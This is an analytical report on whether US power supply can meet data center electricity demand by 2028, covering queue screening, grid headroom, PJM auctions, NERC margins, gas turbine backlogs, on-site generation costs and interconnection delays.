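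Australia's national grid operator had received 44 GW of data center requests by mid-2025, while the country's data centers used 0.45 GW on average. Oxford Economics' *Estimating Data Centre ‘Phantom Demand’* (2025), commissioned by Amazon's AWS, describes three rounds of screening that reduced the requests to 7.9 GW. Network companies judged 14 GW unlikely to go ahead, and the grid operator then applied its own tests of project status and evidence. Finally, Oxford Economics removed duplicates. For example, if three developers had each applied to build the same 200 MW site for one prospective tenant, it kept one application.

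Meeting the forecast would take only 6 GW of that, because existing data centers still have room to fill, and the 6 GW would draw an average of 2.8 GW once full. About six of every seven megawatts requested are therefore "phantom demand". The result depends on a planning scenario that runs to 2058 and on hyperscale sites taking up to 15 years to ramp up, far longer than AI companies are taking to fill buildings in the United States. Amazon is also a large data center owner with an interest in how regulators see its industry. The screening steps are still the best public illustration of how screening shrinks a queue, but the six-sevenths figure shouldn't be applied to American queues without repeating those steps there.

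The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey has long argued that people overestimate how much electricity computers use. *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts* (Koomey, 2026), a guide for regulators written with the energy group GridLab, lists inflated and duplicate requests as an open question that may lead to overestimates. In it, Koomey urges regulators to examine the assumptions behind any forecast of explosive growth. This is good advice, and Gartner's 2024 forecast is a fair example of the kind he warns about. But data centers' share of US electricity rose from about 2% in 2020 to 4.4% in 2023, according to the same guide, and the 2025 forecasts that can now be checked against real data were too low.

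Duplicate requests distort forecasts for the 2030s more than those for 2028. A data center that will run in 2028 should already have a site, a contract and usually a construction crew, and developers don't build the same project twice. BloombergNEF finds that hyperscalers take 5.3 years from the start of planning to completion and other developers take 8.4, so few projects that are only requests today can open by 2028.

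Delay is the bigger risk for 2028. Of the 100 largest US projects, 52 belong to companies that have never built a data center, and those 52 projects total 87 GW. The typical project among the 100 is now 8.7 times the size of the largest one its developer has finished, up from 2.1 times in 2015.

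## Spare capacity on the existing grid

US data centers may need 70–120 GW at the end of 2028, up from the 47 GW BloombergNEF counted at the end of 2025. Existing power plants could supply some of the increase, because many run well below full output for most of the year.

### Why grids have capacity to spare

Utilities build enough capacity to meet peak demand, which may last only a few hours a year. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, Duke University, 2025) compared average with peak demand in 22 areas that account for 95% of the US peak. Average demand was 53% of the peak, and ranged across the areas from 43% in the desert Southwest to 61%.

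Planners express the reserve they keep above the forecast peak as a reserve margin:

reserve margin = (capacity − peak demand) ÷ peak demand

Suppose a region has a forecast peak of 100 GW, average demand of 53 GW and plants that can produce 120 GW, which gives it a reserve margin of 20%. Developers then open data centers that draw 10 GW day and night. In most hours the region still has plenty of spare capacity, but peak demand rises to 110 GW and the margin falls to 9%. Restoring the 20% margin takes 132 GW of plants, so the 10 GW of data centers require 12 GW of new capacity. If the data centers instead cut their grid use whenever total demand would otherwise pass 100 GW, the margin stays at 20% and the region needs no new plants.

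### The Duke estimate

Norris and colleagues calculated how much constant new load each area could take if that load cut back whenever the grid was full. They used hourly demand from 2016 through 2024 and treated the highest summer and winter demand in those years as the most the grid could serve in each season. They added a constant load to every hour and counted any demand above the seasonal limit as curtailment, meaning power the new load would have to do without. They then adjusted the size of the new load until curtailment, averaged over the nine years, reached a chosen share of the energy that load would use if it never cut back.

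| Energy curtailed | New load, all 22 areas | PJM | ERCOT | Hours a year with some curtailment | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 13.3 GW | 6.5 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 17.8 GW | 10.0 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 23.6 GW | 14.7 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

Cutting a new load's yearly energy use by 0.25% equals shutting it off for 22 hours. The cuts are spread over 85 hours because the grid is usually only a little over its limit when they are needed, so the load's power falls by about a quarter on average during those hours. In 88% of the affected hours, at least half of the load can still run.

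In theory, 76 GW would cover all the growth in US data centers through 2028, even at the top of the 70–120 GW range. The real figure is lower because the estimate omits several constraints, the biggest of which is transmission. An area as a whole can be below its old peak while the lines into one county are overloaded, and Norris and colleagues warn that their results don't show how much load could connect without new lines. They also leave out how fast plants can start and change output. Their curtailment figures are nine-year averages, so an operator should expect more curtailment in a year of extreme weather.

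New data centers have also used some of the headroom since 2024. In the reference case of Smith and colleagues, average data center load grows by about 13 GW between 2024 and 2026, a sixth of the 76 GW, though new power plants have also opened. The remaining headroom isn't always where developers want to build. ERCOT expects 23 GW of new data center load by 2030, more than the Texas headroom even at 1% curtailment.

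Two of the study's assumptions lower its estimate of spare capacity. It treats the past demand peak as the limit, although planners hold reserves above it, and it assumes that new load is constant. Those reserves no longer add much capacity in PJM, where they have fallen below target.

### How data centers can cut their grid use

To draw less power from the grid, a data center operator can postpone work that isn't urgent, such as training runs, or send it to a site in another region. It can also slow the chips, move work onto fewer servers and turn off the rest, cool the building in advance, or switch to batteries and backup generators. Field studies by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in 2012 found that data centers could typically shed 10% of their load within 6 to 15 minutes. Google has since postponed non-urgent computing during grid emergencies in Oregon, Nebraska, the Southeast,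 Europe and Taiwan. EPRI began a demonstration program called DCFlex in October 2024.

Slowing the chips reduces a site's power draw only modestly. The 900 W limit in Meta's simulations cuts a GB200 GPU's power by 25%, but GPUs use only about half of a site's power, so the site's draw falls by about 12%, or slightly more with the savings on cooling. That is half the average cut in the Duke scenario, so an operator would have to pause jobs or use its own power for the rest.

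Training is the easiest work to pause, but Smith and colleagues expect its share of AI server power to shrink. Inference is harder to delay because chatbot users won't wait two hours for an answer. But inference servers use a lot of power even when idle, so shutting some down when the rest can handle the traffic could reduce demand. Diesel generators could replace nearly all of a site's grid power, but pollution rules limit their use, and in 2023 Virginia's regulators dropped a plan to relax those rules for data centers. *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter* (Skinner, 2026) reports that in an emergency, grid operators can ask the Department of Energy for authority to order large customers onto backup generators.

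### Why operators resist

One megawatt can run about 400 Blackwell GPUs at 2.5 kW each. At October's rental price of $6.01 an hour, they would earn about $21 million a year if customers rented them all the time. Giving up 0.25% of that revenue would cost about $53,000. At PJM's latest capacity price of $325 per megawatt-day, the operator could earn up to $119,000 a year for promising to cut that megawatt when the grid is short of power.

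Flexibility therefore pays for itself, but the gain is only about half a percent of revenue, which is a weak reason to accept any risk. Data center companies promise their customers continuous service and pay penalties when they fail. In buildings with many tenants, someone also has to decide whose work stops. Norris and colleagues add that utilities designed most demand response programs, in which customers agree to cut their power use, for factories. The demand response offered in PJM's auctions fell from 10.8 GW for 2018/19 to 7.7 GW for 2028/29, while the price roughly doubled.

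A faster connection is a much stronger incentive. At the same rental price, opening one month earlier would be worth about $1.8 million per megawatt, over 30 times the cost of the curtailment. A company that can't get power any other way should accept 85 hours of interruption a year.

### Where margins are already thin

NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026) finds that 13 of the 23 areas it covers in North America face a risk of shortages. NERC rates an area as high risk if its planned supply falls short of the area's own target or if simulations show more than 2.4 hours of shortage a year. Areas at elevated risk would run short mainly in extreme weather. The table gives summer margins, except for the Northwest, where demand peaks in winter. MISO's grid runs from the upper Midwest to Louisiana, and SPP's covers much of the Great Plains.

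| Area | 2028 margin (target) | 2030 margin (target) | Simulated shortage in 2027 | Simulated shortage in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MISO | 9.5% (8.5%) | 4.3% (8.5%) | 0.2 hours | 6.6 hours |
| PJM | 24.3% (21.9%) | 13.9% (26.3%) | 0.6 hours | 10.0 hours |
| ERCOT | 31.8% (13.8%) | 29.9% (13.8%) | 1.0 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Northwest | 23.3% (16.1%) | 15.7% (15.5%) | 0 hours | 85 hours |
| SPP | 28.4% (19.0%) | 22.6% (19.0%) | 0 hours | 0 hours |
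| Southeast | 29.8% (15.0%) | 20.9% (15.0%) | 0 hours | 0 hours |

MISO becomes high risk in 2028 because of a winter shortfall, and PJM and ERCOT follow in 2029. ERCOT is rated high risk despite a margin of twice its target, partly because Texas's riskiest hours are moving into the evening, when solar panels produce little. The margin also already depends on flexible load. A 2025 state law lets ERCOT order large new customers to cut their power use before and during emergencies, and ERCOT counts 13.3 GW of demand response for 2026 and 53.1 GW for 2030. Adding the Duke headroom to that margin would count the same flexibility twice.

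The grid has coped so far. NERC identified no high-risk regions for summer 2026, although analysts quoted in *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn't Settled the Capacity Question* (Larson, 2026) called this a reprieve. *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements* (Walton, 2026) reports that the grid is also better prepared for this winter, but that limits on pipelines and power lines could still cause shortages in parts of the Midwest, Southeast and New England.

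In *Review of NERC's 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment*, written for four environmental groups, Brooks, Goggin and Wilson (2026) argue that NERC is too pessimistic. NERC counts future plants only if they have signed connection agreements, but Brooks and colleagues find that many others will probably open by 2030, even after allowing for the large share of projects that drop out. NERC also counts imports only if they are under firm contract, whereas MISO imported over 13 GW during Winter Storm Uri and passed 5 GW of it on to SPP.

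The point about imports is the most useful one for 2028 because the lines already exist. Brooks and colleagues' argument that data centers will need less power than utilities forecast is weaker because it relies partly on a May 2024 estimate that chip supply would limit US growth to 65 GW by 2030. Nvidia and Broadcom now expect to ship 27–32 GW of chips worldwide in 2027 alone. NERC notes that its data date from mid-2025 and omit plants in new fast-track programs. In MISO, those plants would remove the projected shortfall if they open on time.

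### What PJM's auctions show

The sellers in PJM's capacity auctions are power plants and customers who promise demand response. The July 2026 auction covered June 2028 through May 2029. The table, from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026), gives results for selected years:

| Delivery year | Target margin | Margin obtained | Price per megawatt-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021/22 | 14.7% | 21.5% | $140.00 |
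| 2024/25 | 17.7% | 20.4% | $28.92 |
| 2025/26 | 17.8% | 18.5% | $269.92 |
| 2026/27 | 18.6% | 18.9% | $329.17 |
| 2027/28 | 20.0% | 14.9% | $333.44 |
| 2028/29 | 20.0% | 14.7% | $325.00 |

PJM's capacity auction for 2027/28, held in December 2025, was the first to miss its requirement since the market began in 2007. It would have just met the 2021/22 target, but PJM now calculates that it needs a higher reserve to meet the one-day-in-ten-years standard.

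The shortfall of 6,831 MW is measured after PJM discounts each resource for how reliably it is likely to perform. PJM's *2028/2029 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026) forecasts a peak of 165,954 MW, so a 20% margin requires about 199 GW of plants and demand response. The discount averages 22%, which reduces the requirement to 156,013 MW. PJM obtained 149,182 MW. Without the discount, the gap is 8,716 MW.

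PJM has committed capacity of about 190 GW before the discount, some 24 GW above the forecast peak, and it has time to buy more, so missing the requirement does not mean that 6.8 GW of customers will lose power. But PJM says it would have to operate with "slimmer reserves and greater level of risk". The forecast assumes typical weather, and demand in July 2026 already exceeded it by about 2 GW.

By NERC's figures, PJM exceeds its target in 2028, but the auction fell short of it. NERC counts planned plants with signed agreements, while the auction includes only capacity that owners have committed. Owners kept 6.2 GW of PJM's existing and planned capacity out of the auction, either by withholding it or through exemptions. Some of it may run on a hot day, but PJM can't rely on it.

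Despite high prices, new plants and upgrades to existing ones added only 525 MW in the latest auction, down from 774 MW in the one before. Most of the increase in supply came from smaller discounts and from owners who offered capacity they had previously held back. A price cap may have discouraged some investment. Without it, the price would have reached $554.72, according to New Project Media's *PJM auction hits price cap, clears 6.8 GW short of reliability requirement*. PJM also held the auction about 23 months before the delivery year instead of the usual three years or more, which left developers little time to build.

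The risk grows quickly if demand keeps rising. In the worst case of a study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator, outages occur on more than 13 days a year by 2030, over 100 times what the planning standard allows (DiGangi, 2026, *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues*). PJM is preparing an emergency purchase of capacity and rules for curtailing data centers (Patel, 2026, *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*).

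Flexible data centers could close the 2028/29 gap on their own. Each gigawatt of data center load that reliably leaves the grid at critical hours lowers PJM's requirement by 0.94 GW, so about 7.3 GW would be enough. That is nearly as much as all the demand response now offered in PJM, but about half of the new load that the Duke study found the region could add at 0.25% curtailment.

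## New power plants by 2028, on the grid and at data center sites

US developers planned to open 86 GW of new power plants in 2026, according to EIA (2026). That would be a record, up from 53 GW in 2025, which was the most since 2002. But solar panels and batteries make up nearly 80% of the plan, and grid operators can count on only part of their maximum output when demand peaks. Gas plants, which can run at any hour, account for 6.3 GW. Manufacturers have booked gas turbine orders into 2031, so some data center companies are building smaller plants of their own.

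### What new grid plants add at the peak

Developers rarely finish everything they plan. EIA's *U.S. developers report half of new electric generating capacity will come from solar* (2025) reported that in mid-2025 developers expected to add 64 GW that year. They finished 83% of it. Solar fell further behind, with about 15 GW completed of the 21 GW planned for the second half of the year. Some of the 86 GW planned for 2026 probably comes from projects delayed from 2025.

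The table below converts the 2026 plan into firm capacity, using the breakdown in the National Association of Manufacturers' summary, *U.S. Electric Generating Capacity Expected to Reach Record High in 2026* (2026). The firm shares are round numbers, close to the ratings PJM has given each type of plant in recent capacity auctions.

| Source | Planned for 2026 | Assumed firm share | Firm capacity |
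|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 43.4 GW | 10% | 4 GW |
| Batteries | 24.0 GW | 50% | 12 GW |
| Wind | 11.8 GW | 40% | 5 GW |
| Gas | 6.3 GW | 75% | 5 GW |
| Total | 85.5 GW | 30% | 26 GW |

These shares suit a grid like PJM's, where many of the riskiest hours fall on winter mornings and evenings, when the wind is often strong and the sun is down. On a grid that runs short on summer afternoons, solar counts for more and wind for less. Gas plants lose part of their rating to breakdowns and winter fuel shortages.

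Batteries provide almost half of the firm capacity in the table, but they only store energy that other plants produce. Most grid batteries can run at full output for about four hours. As a region adds more, they cover the short evening peaks and the remaining shortages last longer, so each new battery helps less. EIA (2026) counted nearly 52 GW of US batteries in mid-2026 and another 54 GW planned by the end of 2028, of which 26 GW is due in 2027 and 14 GW in 2028. The 2028 figure may be lower only because batteries take about two years to build and developers haven't reported all their projects yet.

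Retirements offset part of the gain. Foley & Lardner, a law firm, cites EIA projections that solar, wind and battery capacity will grow by about 83 GW by May 2027 while fossil fuel and nuclear capacity shrinks by nearly 4.7 GW. If that period is about a year and developers add gas plants at the 2026 rate, the decline implies that owners will retire about 11 GW of older plants.

At the 2025 completion rate, the 26 GW of firm capacity in the table falls to about 21 GW. Subtracting retirements, rated at 75% like gas, leaves about 13 GW a year, or nearly 40 GW from 2026 through 2028 if the following years are similar. That is more than the 23 GW of data center demand growth in the low estimate for 2028 but only about half of the 73 GW in the high one, and other customers need part of it too. McKinsey's *Powering AI* gives a similar balance for 2030, with about 100 GW of committed new capacity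 and 50–75 GW of coal and older gas plants that owners are expected to close. Utilities can improve the balance by keeping old plants open longer, and some already do.

Nuclear plants have the highest firm share, around 95%, but will add little by 2028. Owners have moved to restart three closed US reactors: Palisades in Michigan, Three Mile Island Unit 1 in Pennsylvania and Duane Arnold in Iowa. Together they have about 2.2 GW of capacity, but Duane Arnold's owner planned to restart it in 2029. McKinsey expects most nuclear growth over the next decade to come from running existing plants longer and upgrading them. It doesn't expect small modular reactors to add much capacity before the mid-2030s.

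### The queue for gas turbines

A gas turbine burns gas to spin a generator. A simple-cycle plant has only the gas turbine, while a combined-cycle plant also uses the hot exhaust to make steam for a second turbine, which yields more electricity from the same fuel. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi make most of the world's large gas turbines.

By GE Vernova's own count, its gas turbine orders and reservations rose from 62 GW to 83 GW in the last quarter of 2025. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) puts them at 100 GW in the first quarter of 2026 and 116 GW in the second. The company signed 20 GW of new agreements in the second quarter and shipped 3 GW (Jaffe, 2026). Siemens Energy had a backlog of 69 GW and Mitsubishi had 35 GW of large turbines, so the three companies had about 220 GW in total.

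The latest results suggest that the queue is still growing, though perhaps more slowly. GE Vernova's total orders, which include transformers and other grid equipment, rose 96% in the third quarter to $29.3 billion, according to *GE Vernova* (2026), a report on the German site FinanzNachrichten. Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders* indicates that turbine orders have slowed.

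About half of the 80 GW of turbines that GE Vernova (2025) expected to have under contract at the end of 2025 were slot reservations. The customer pays to hold a place in the production schedule and signs a firm order later. A reservation is less binding than an order, so some of these plants may never be built, and cancellations would free slots for other buyers. A buyer who needs a turbine before 2031 can also try to take over someone else's slot.

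GE Vernova has expanded cautiously. In October 2025 it saw no case for making more than 20 GW a year, according to Utility Dive (2025). By December it was looking for extra output from its two existing gas turbine factories, including 2 GW at Belfort in France. It aimed to reach 20 GW a year by the third quarter of 2026, but in the second quarter it shipped at an annual rate of only 12 GW. Delivering the whole 116 GW by the end of 2031 would take an average of 21 GW a year.

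Turbine makers have reason to be wary of expanding, because orders collapsed after the gas boom of the early 2000s and left them with idle factories. They can also profit from scarcity. Windkraft-Journal's *Alle Finanzziele erreicht* (2026) reported that Siemens Energy's profit margin before special items more than doubled to 12.4% in its 2026 fiscal year, and that the company announced up to €9 billion in additional share buybacks. It evidently has money it could spend on factories.

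A gas plant ordered now will almost certainly miss 2028. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) puts construction at 40 months for a simple-cycle plant and 42 months for a combined-cycle one, and about 30% of that work cannot start until the turbine arrives. If the turbine arrives in 36 months, the fastest delivery any manufacturer has reported, the plant takes about four years. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) gives turbine lead times of five to seven years.

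Under the same assumptions, a turbine has to arrive by the end of 2027 to be running a year later. Customers have already booked those turbines, and only some will go to the United States. Industrial Info Resources tracks more than $55 billion of projects involving GE Vernova, of which just over $15 billion, or 27%, are in the United States and Canada. If GE Vernova makes 20 GW a year, the other two manufacturers produce in proportion to their backlogs, and 27% of all three companies' output goes to North America, the region will get about 10 GW of large turbines a year. The estimate is rough because the project values cover equipment besides gas turbines, but it suggests that new gas plants could exceed the 6.3 GW planned for 2026 in the next two years, though not by much.

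### Workers and incentives

If more turbines were available, there would soon be too few workers to install them. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimates that the United States will need over 140,000 more skilled workers by 2030. According to 李, CSIS thinks the existing workforce can install about 10–20 GW of new gas capacity a year.

The 6.3 GW planned for the grid in 2026 is well below that limit, but data center companies hire from the same pool of electricians, welders and pipefitters for their own plants. If they install on-site turbines and engines at the pace Morgan Stanley forecasts, about 6 GW a year, the total would be nearly 13 GW, within the CSIS range. Labor could become the tighter limit if turbine makers raised their output. The data centers being built at the same time also need electricians.

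High electricity prices don't necessarily speed up construction. Crosier and colleagues model a grid based on Texas, with 55 GW of ordinary demand growing by 3% a year and 8 GW of data center demand growing by 6 GW a year. If nobody builds new supply, the average wholesale price doubles from $30 to $60 per megawatt-hour in ten years. Based on the study's numbers, supply would have to grow by nearly 8 GW a year to keep the price steady.

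Each new plant lowers the price for all the others, including those the same investor already owns, so an investor who builds that much loses the high price that justified the investment. Crosier and colleagues find that a revenue-maximizing owner may stop building while demand is still growing. The risk that forecast data centers never open makes investors more hesitant. The Crosier model leaves out retirements, outages and transmission limits, so it is better evidence about incentives than about Texas prices.

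### Power plants at the data center

A company with its own plant doesn't have to wait for a utility to build one or for the grid operator to study the connection. A third of planned US data centers intend to generate power on site, mostly from gas, according to Cleanview research cited in *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* (Marshall, 2026). In a 2025 McKinsey survey of power industry leaders, 65% expected to deploy some on-site power, and nearly 60% expected to have permanent on-site generation by 2030, even after the grid became available.

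Some states now require it, beginning with Delaware in August (Arshad, 2026, *A 'mismatch in timing'*). Arshad also cites a calculation by the insurance broker Howden that data centers would need about 110 GW of off-grid power by 2030 if they keep growing at their current rate but take no more than their present 5% of grid capacity. Howden considers that unlikely.

xAI was among the first to do this on a large scale, with gas turbines at its Colossus data center in Memphis. Newkirk and colleagues cite a 2025 report that OpenAI would follow with turbines at its first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas. Companies have announced much larger projects since then. Fermi America, led by the former energy secretary Rick Perry, plans a complex in Texas that would run on gas and nuclear power.

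Developers can choose among several kinds of equipment:

- **Aeroderivative turbines** are based on aircraft engines and typically produce 30–60 MW each. Makers deliver them nearly complete, and some owners rent them out on trailers.
- **Reciprocating engines** work like very large truck engines and produce up to about 20 MW each. They start quickly and stay fairly efficient when running below full power.
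- **Fuel cells** turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction without burning it. They come in small modules, so a developer can add them as the data center fills.
- **Solar panels with batteries** need no fuel or turbine, but they take a lot of land and have to be large enough for cloudy weeks.

Small units are easier to get than the big turbines in utility plants, and a site can start operating with a few of them while crews install the rest. Newkirk and colleagues warn that the stock of spare and rental turbines will eventually run out. These turbines also take up some of the industry's production capacity and skilled labor, so the shortages still partly affect on-site plants.

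### The turbines a 1 GW site needs

When one plant fails, a grid can cover the loss with thousands of others, but a data center without a grid connection needs its own spares. Suppose a site needs 1 GW at its peak and buys 50 MW turbines that lose 10% of their output on hot days. It needs 23 of them, producing 45 MW each, to carry the full load, before adding any spares.

If each turbine is out of service 5% of the time, for maintenance or because of a breakdown, all 23 will be working only 31% of the time. The chance that at least 23 are available rises with every spare:

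| Turbines installed | Total rating | Hours with enough power for the full load |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 1,150 MW | 31% |
| 25 | 1,250 MW | 87% |
| 27 | 1,350 MW | 99.0% |
| 29 | 1,450 MW | 99.95% |

A site therefore needs about 1.45 GW of turbines to supply 1 GW of load almost without interruption. If diesel generators covered the remaining 1% of hours, about 88 a year, 1.35 GW would be enough. Larger turbines would require more spare capacity. With 250 MW units, the site would need eight, or 2 GW, to meet the full load more than 99.9% of the time, because each failure removes capacity equal to a quarter of the load.

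The calculation assumes that turbines fail independently, but a broken pipeline would stop them all. It also ignores that owners can schedule maintenance for cooler months, when each turbine produces more. Even so, going off the grid requires spare turbines that headline gigawatt figures leave out. The calculation gives a reserve of 35–45% above peak demand, compared with PJM's target of 20%, so an isolated data center uses more of the scarce turbines than it would on a shared grid.

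During AI training, thousands of GPUs start and stop computing together, and a server's power draw can change by thousands of watts within milliseconds. Turbines can't follow such rapid swings, so an isolated site also needs batteries or similar equipment to smooth them. Newkirk and colleagues estimate that passing all the electricity used for computing through power-conditioning equipment would add about 6% to the cost of electricity in their solar designs.

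### Fuel and air permits

Small simple-cycle plants use a lot of gas, about 11,600 British thermal units (Btu) per kilowatt-hour. That figure is implied by Newkirk and colleagues' model, in which each extra dollar per million Btu (MMBtu) of gas adds 1.16 cents to the cost of a kilowatt-hour. A 1 GW site running at full load would need roughly 270 million cubic feet a day. At the study's eastern Colorado price of $7.70 per MMBtu, fuel alone would cost about 9 cents per kilowatt-hour. Combined-cycle plants use less fuel, but in the study they made sense only for sites above about 180 MW where gas was expensive.

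A site that depends on gas needs at least one pipeline with spare capacity, and preferably two. McKinsey expects competition for pipelines to delay some gas plants, both on the grid and at data centers. Building near a gas field avoids much of that delay because it doesn't require a long new pipeline, for which developers can struggle to get land rights in time.

Turbines and engines also emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and large sources need an air permit. Developers have sometimes treated rented turbines as temporary equipment so they could start sooner. In Memphis, environmental groups objected that xAI was running turbines without a permit, and the county health department granted one for 15 turbines in July 2025. Fuel cells don't burn the gas, so they emit far less nitrogen oxide and can be easier to get approved.

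### What a faster start is worth

Generating power on site usually costs more than buying it from the grid. In a comparison published in November 2026, Newkirk and colleagues tested whether starting earlier makes up for the difference. They modeled a data center with 100,000 H100-class GPUs and a peak load of about 131 MW at 4,317 locations in the 48 contiguous states. For each location, they estimated the hourly load from measured training power and local weather, then searched for the cheapest system that could meet the full load in at least 99% of hours.

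The study compares a grid connection, an off-grid gas plant with diesel backup, and two off-grid systems that use solar panels and batteries. One of the solar designs converts its power to alternating current (AC), which the grid carries, while the other keeps it as direct current (DC), which panels and batteries produce and chips use. Removing the conversion equipment makes the DC system 18% cheaper on average, a saving of about 9 cents per kilowatt-hour.

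Newkirk and colleagues then add the value of the computing that a company forgoes while it waits for power:

speed-adjusted cost = (construction and running costs + idle GPU-hours × rental price) ÷ electricity delivered

The analysis discounts future amounts by 7% a year and values each GPU-hour at $2.40, the rental price of an H100. Solar with batteries takes two years to build, gas takes about four, and a grid connection takes two and a half to five, depending on the state.

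| Time to build a gas plant | DC solar and batteries cheapest | Gas cheapest | Grid cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 85% of locations | Almost none | 15% |
| 3 years | 56% | 35% | 9% |

Ignoring the value of getting power sooner, the grid is generally the cheapest source. In the Permian Basin of West Texas, electricity costs 27 cents per kilowatt-hour from the DC system and 33 cents from the AC version, while grid power in Houston costs 5.5 cents. Power from gas plants of 10–20 MW costs 25–30 cents. The cost of solar depends mainly on the five days of the year with the least sunshine. It is 21 cents at a site in western Colorado and 61 cents at one in foggy northern California, although the two get almost the same annual sunlight.

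The extra cost of solar is small compared with the income from the chips. Paying 27 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 5.5 adds about $1.9 million a year for each megawatt, roughly a month of rental income from the GPUs that megawatt powers.

The 85% figure probably overstates the case for solar, because the formula counts the full rental price as lost without subtracting the cost of the chips. A developer facing a four-year wait for a grid connection wouldn't buy its GPUs until the fourth year, but the full price is the right measure for a company like Amazon that already has racks in a warehouse. At the median location, the grid becomes cheaper than solar once a GPU-hour is worth less than $1.61, so a developer who keeps less than two-thirds of the rental price as profit would often do better to wait for the grid.

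Some of the protective equipment for large DC systems isn't on the market yet, and no one has tested a complete system at 100 MW or more. The study leaves out engines and fuel cells and gives every gas turbine a three-year delivery time, so it compares solar with only the slowest kinds of on-site gas. That comparison doesn't cover a company that can rent turbines or buy engines this year.

Solar would also be harder to build at a gigawatt than at 131 MW. Matching the site's yearly energy use would take about 3.8 GW of panels, assuming its average load is 86% of its peak, as for the servers in the study, and the panels produce as much per megawatt as the average large US solar plant. At the study's 4.17 acres per megawatt, they would cover about 25 square miles, before adding panels for battery losses and cloudy weeks. A two-year project that starts in December 2026 would finish in December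 2028, leaving no time for delays over land or permits.

McKinsey doesn't expect solar and batteries to be the sole source of power at large sites, and most companies planning on-site generation have chosen gas. Combining the two may work better for 2028 than either alone. Relying only on solar and batteries becomes expensive because the system has to be large enough to get through the worst cloudy week. A few gas engines or fuel cells could cover that week with much less fuel than a plant that runs all year. Newkirk and colleagues suggest studying such combinations but haven't yet modeled them.

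## Getting a data center connected

Most planned US data centers won't generate their own power, so they can open only once a utility connects them. Newkirk and colleagues estimate that the wait is two and a half to five years. Most of that time goes to studies, contracts, permits and work on the surrounding grid, and only a small part to running a cable to the site.

### Separate waits for power plants and customers

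The Belfer Center at Harvard's figure of four to five years for a connection applies to power plants. In PJM, a plant's developer applies to the grid operator, which studies requests in groups over three rounds. Developers can drop out after each round, and those who stay sign an agreement and pay for the grid upgrades their plants require.

PJM began the third round for one group of projects on July 8, according to its *Informational Report on Stakeholder Processes Addressing Resource Adequacy for New Large Loads* (2026). Except for some plants that PJM admitted later to improve reliability, these projects applied by September 2021 and have waited about five years or more. Grid operators are reforming the process, but the trade group Advanced Energy United had seen no evidence by June that they were handling requests faster, as Howland (2026) reported in *Grid operators making 'significant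 progress' on generator interconnection reform*.

Data center developers apply to the local utility. PJM (2026) states that it has no connection queue for customers. Each utility has its own forms, studies and timetable. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, noted in its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) that PJM's tariff, the rulebook for using its grid, has no study procedure for large customers.

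Without a common queue, it is hard to tell how many requests are real. PJM now wants utilities to back their load forecasts for the next few years with firm commitments, such as signed service contracts, and utilities must ask customers whether they have applied elsewhere. Utilities have since cut their forecasts for large customers so much that PJM's planned emergency purchase of capacity could shrink from 6,800 MW to 630 MW, according to Jefferies analysts cited in Howland (2026), *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*.

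Studying plants and customers separately can also lead to unnecessary construction. A new plant next to a new data center may need fewer grid upgrades than either would need alone, because much of the power does not have to travel far.

### Why spare power may not reach a site

A utility's load study tests whether the local grid can carry the new demand, including when equipment fails. Suppose two lines, each able to carry 1,000 MW, feed a county whose customers use 700 MW at the peak. Planners require the grid to keep working after any single line fails, so the county can safely use only 1,000 MW, which leaves 300 MW spare. To serve a 500 MW data center, the county would need a third line, even though the existing two are only 35% full at the peak and plants elsewhere in the state may be idle.

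If the data center could drop 200 MW as soon as a line failed, it could connect without the third line. A data center may have to offer both this kind of flexibility, which depends on the state of one or two local lines, and the kind in the Duke study, which depends on total demand across a region.

Substations can also be too small. Long lines use high voltage because doubling the voltage halves the current needed for the same power and cuts the heat lost in the wires by three-quarters. A 1.3 GW campus supplied at 345,000 volts draws about 2,200 amps through each of the line's three phases. Transformers at the substation then lower the voltage, and the same rule about failures applies to them. A site that needs 1,000 MW from 400 MW transformers must have four, so that three can carry the load when one is out of service.

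Circuit breakers disconnect a short-circuited line by interrupting a current many times larger than normal. New lines and power plants raise that current, so a connection in one place can force the utility to replace breakers elsewhere.

Manufacturers build large transformers and high-voltage breakers to order, and delivery often takes two years or more. With a two-year wait, equipment ordered this month would arrive around the end of 2028 and still need installation and testing. A site whose utility hasn't ordered the equipment by now probably won't be connected by the end of 2028 unless the utility has spares.

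Major transmission lines take longer. In September, New York's regulators approved a $3.3 billion, 90-mile line that should improve power delivery to the southern part of the state by 2030 (Walton, 2026, *New York regulators approve 90-mile transmission line*). That is more than three years after the approval, and the developers had already spent time on routes and applications.

### From study to switch-on

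After the study, the utility gives the developer a list of upgrades with an estimated cost and completion date. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP) requires up to three more studies for large customers than for others. It charges a $10,000 application fee and a $100,000 deposit, and another $200,000 if the site needs a detailed simulation of fast electrical disturbances. FERC expects the deposits to discourage speculative requests. That seems optimistic, because SPP's threshold for a large customer on its high-voltage lines is 50 MW, and a site that size would cost about $3 billion at Huang's $60 billion per gigawatt. This is about ten thousand times the fee and deposits combined.

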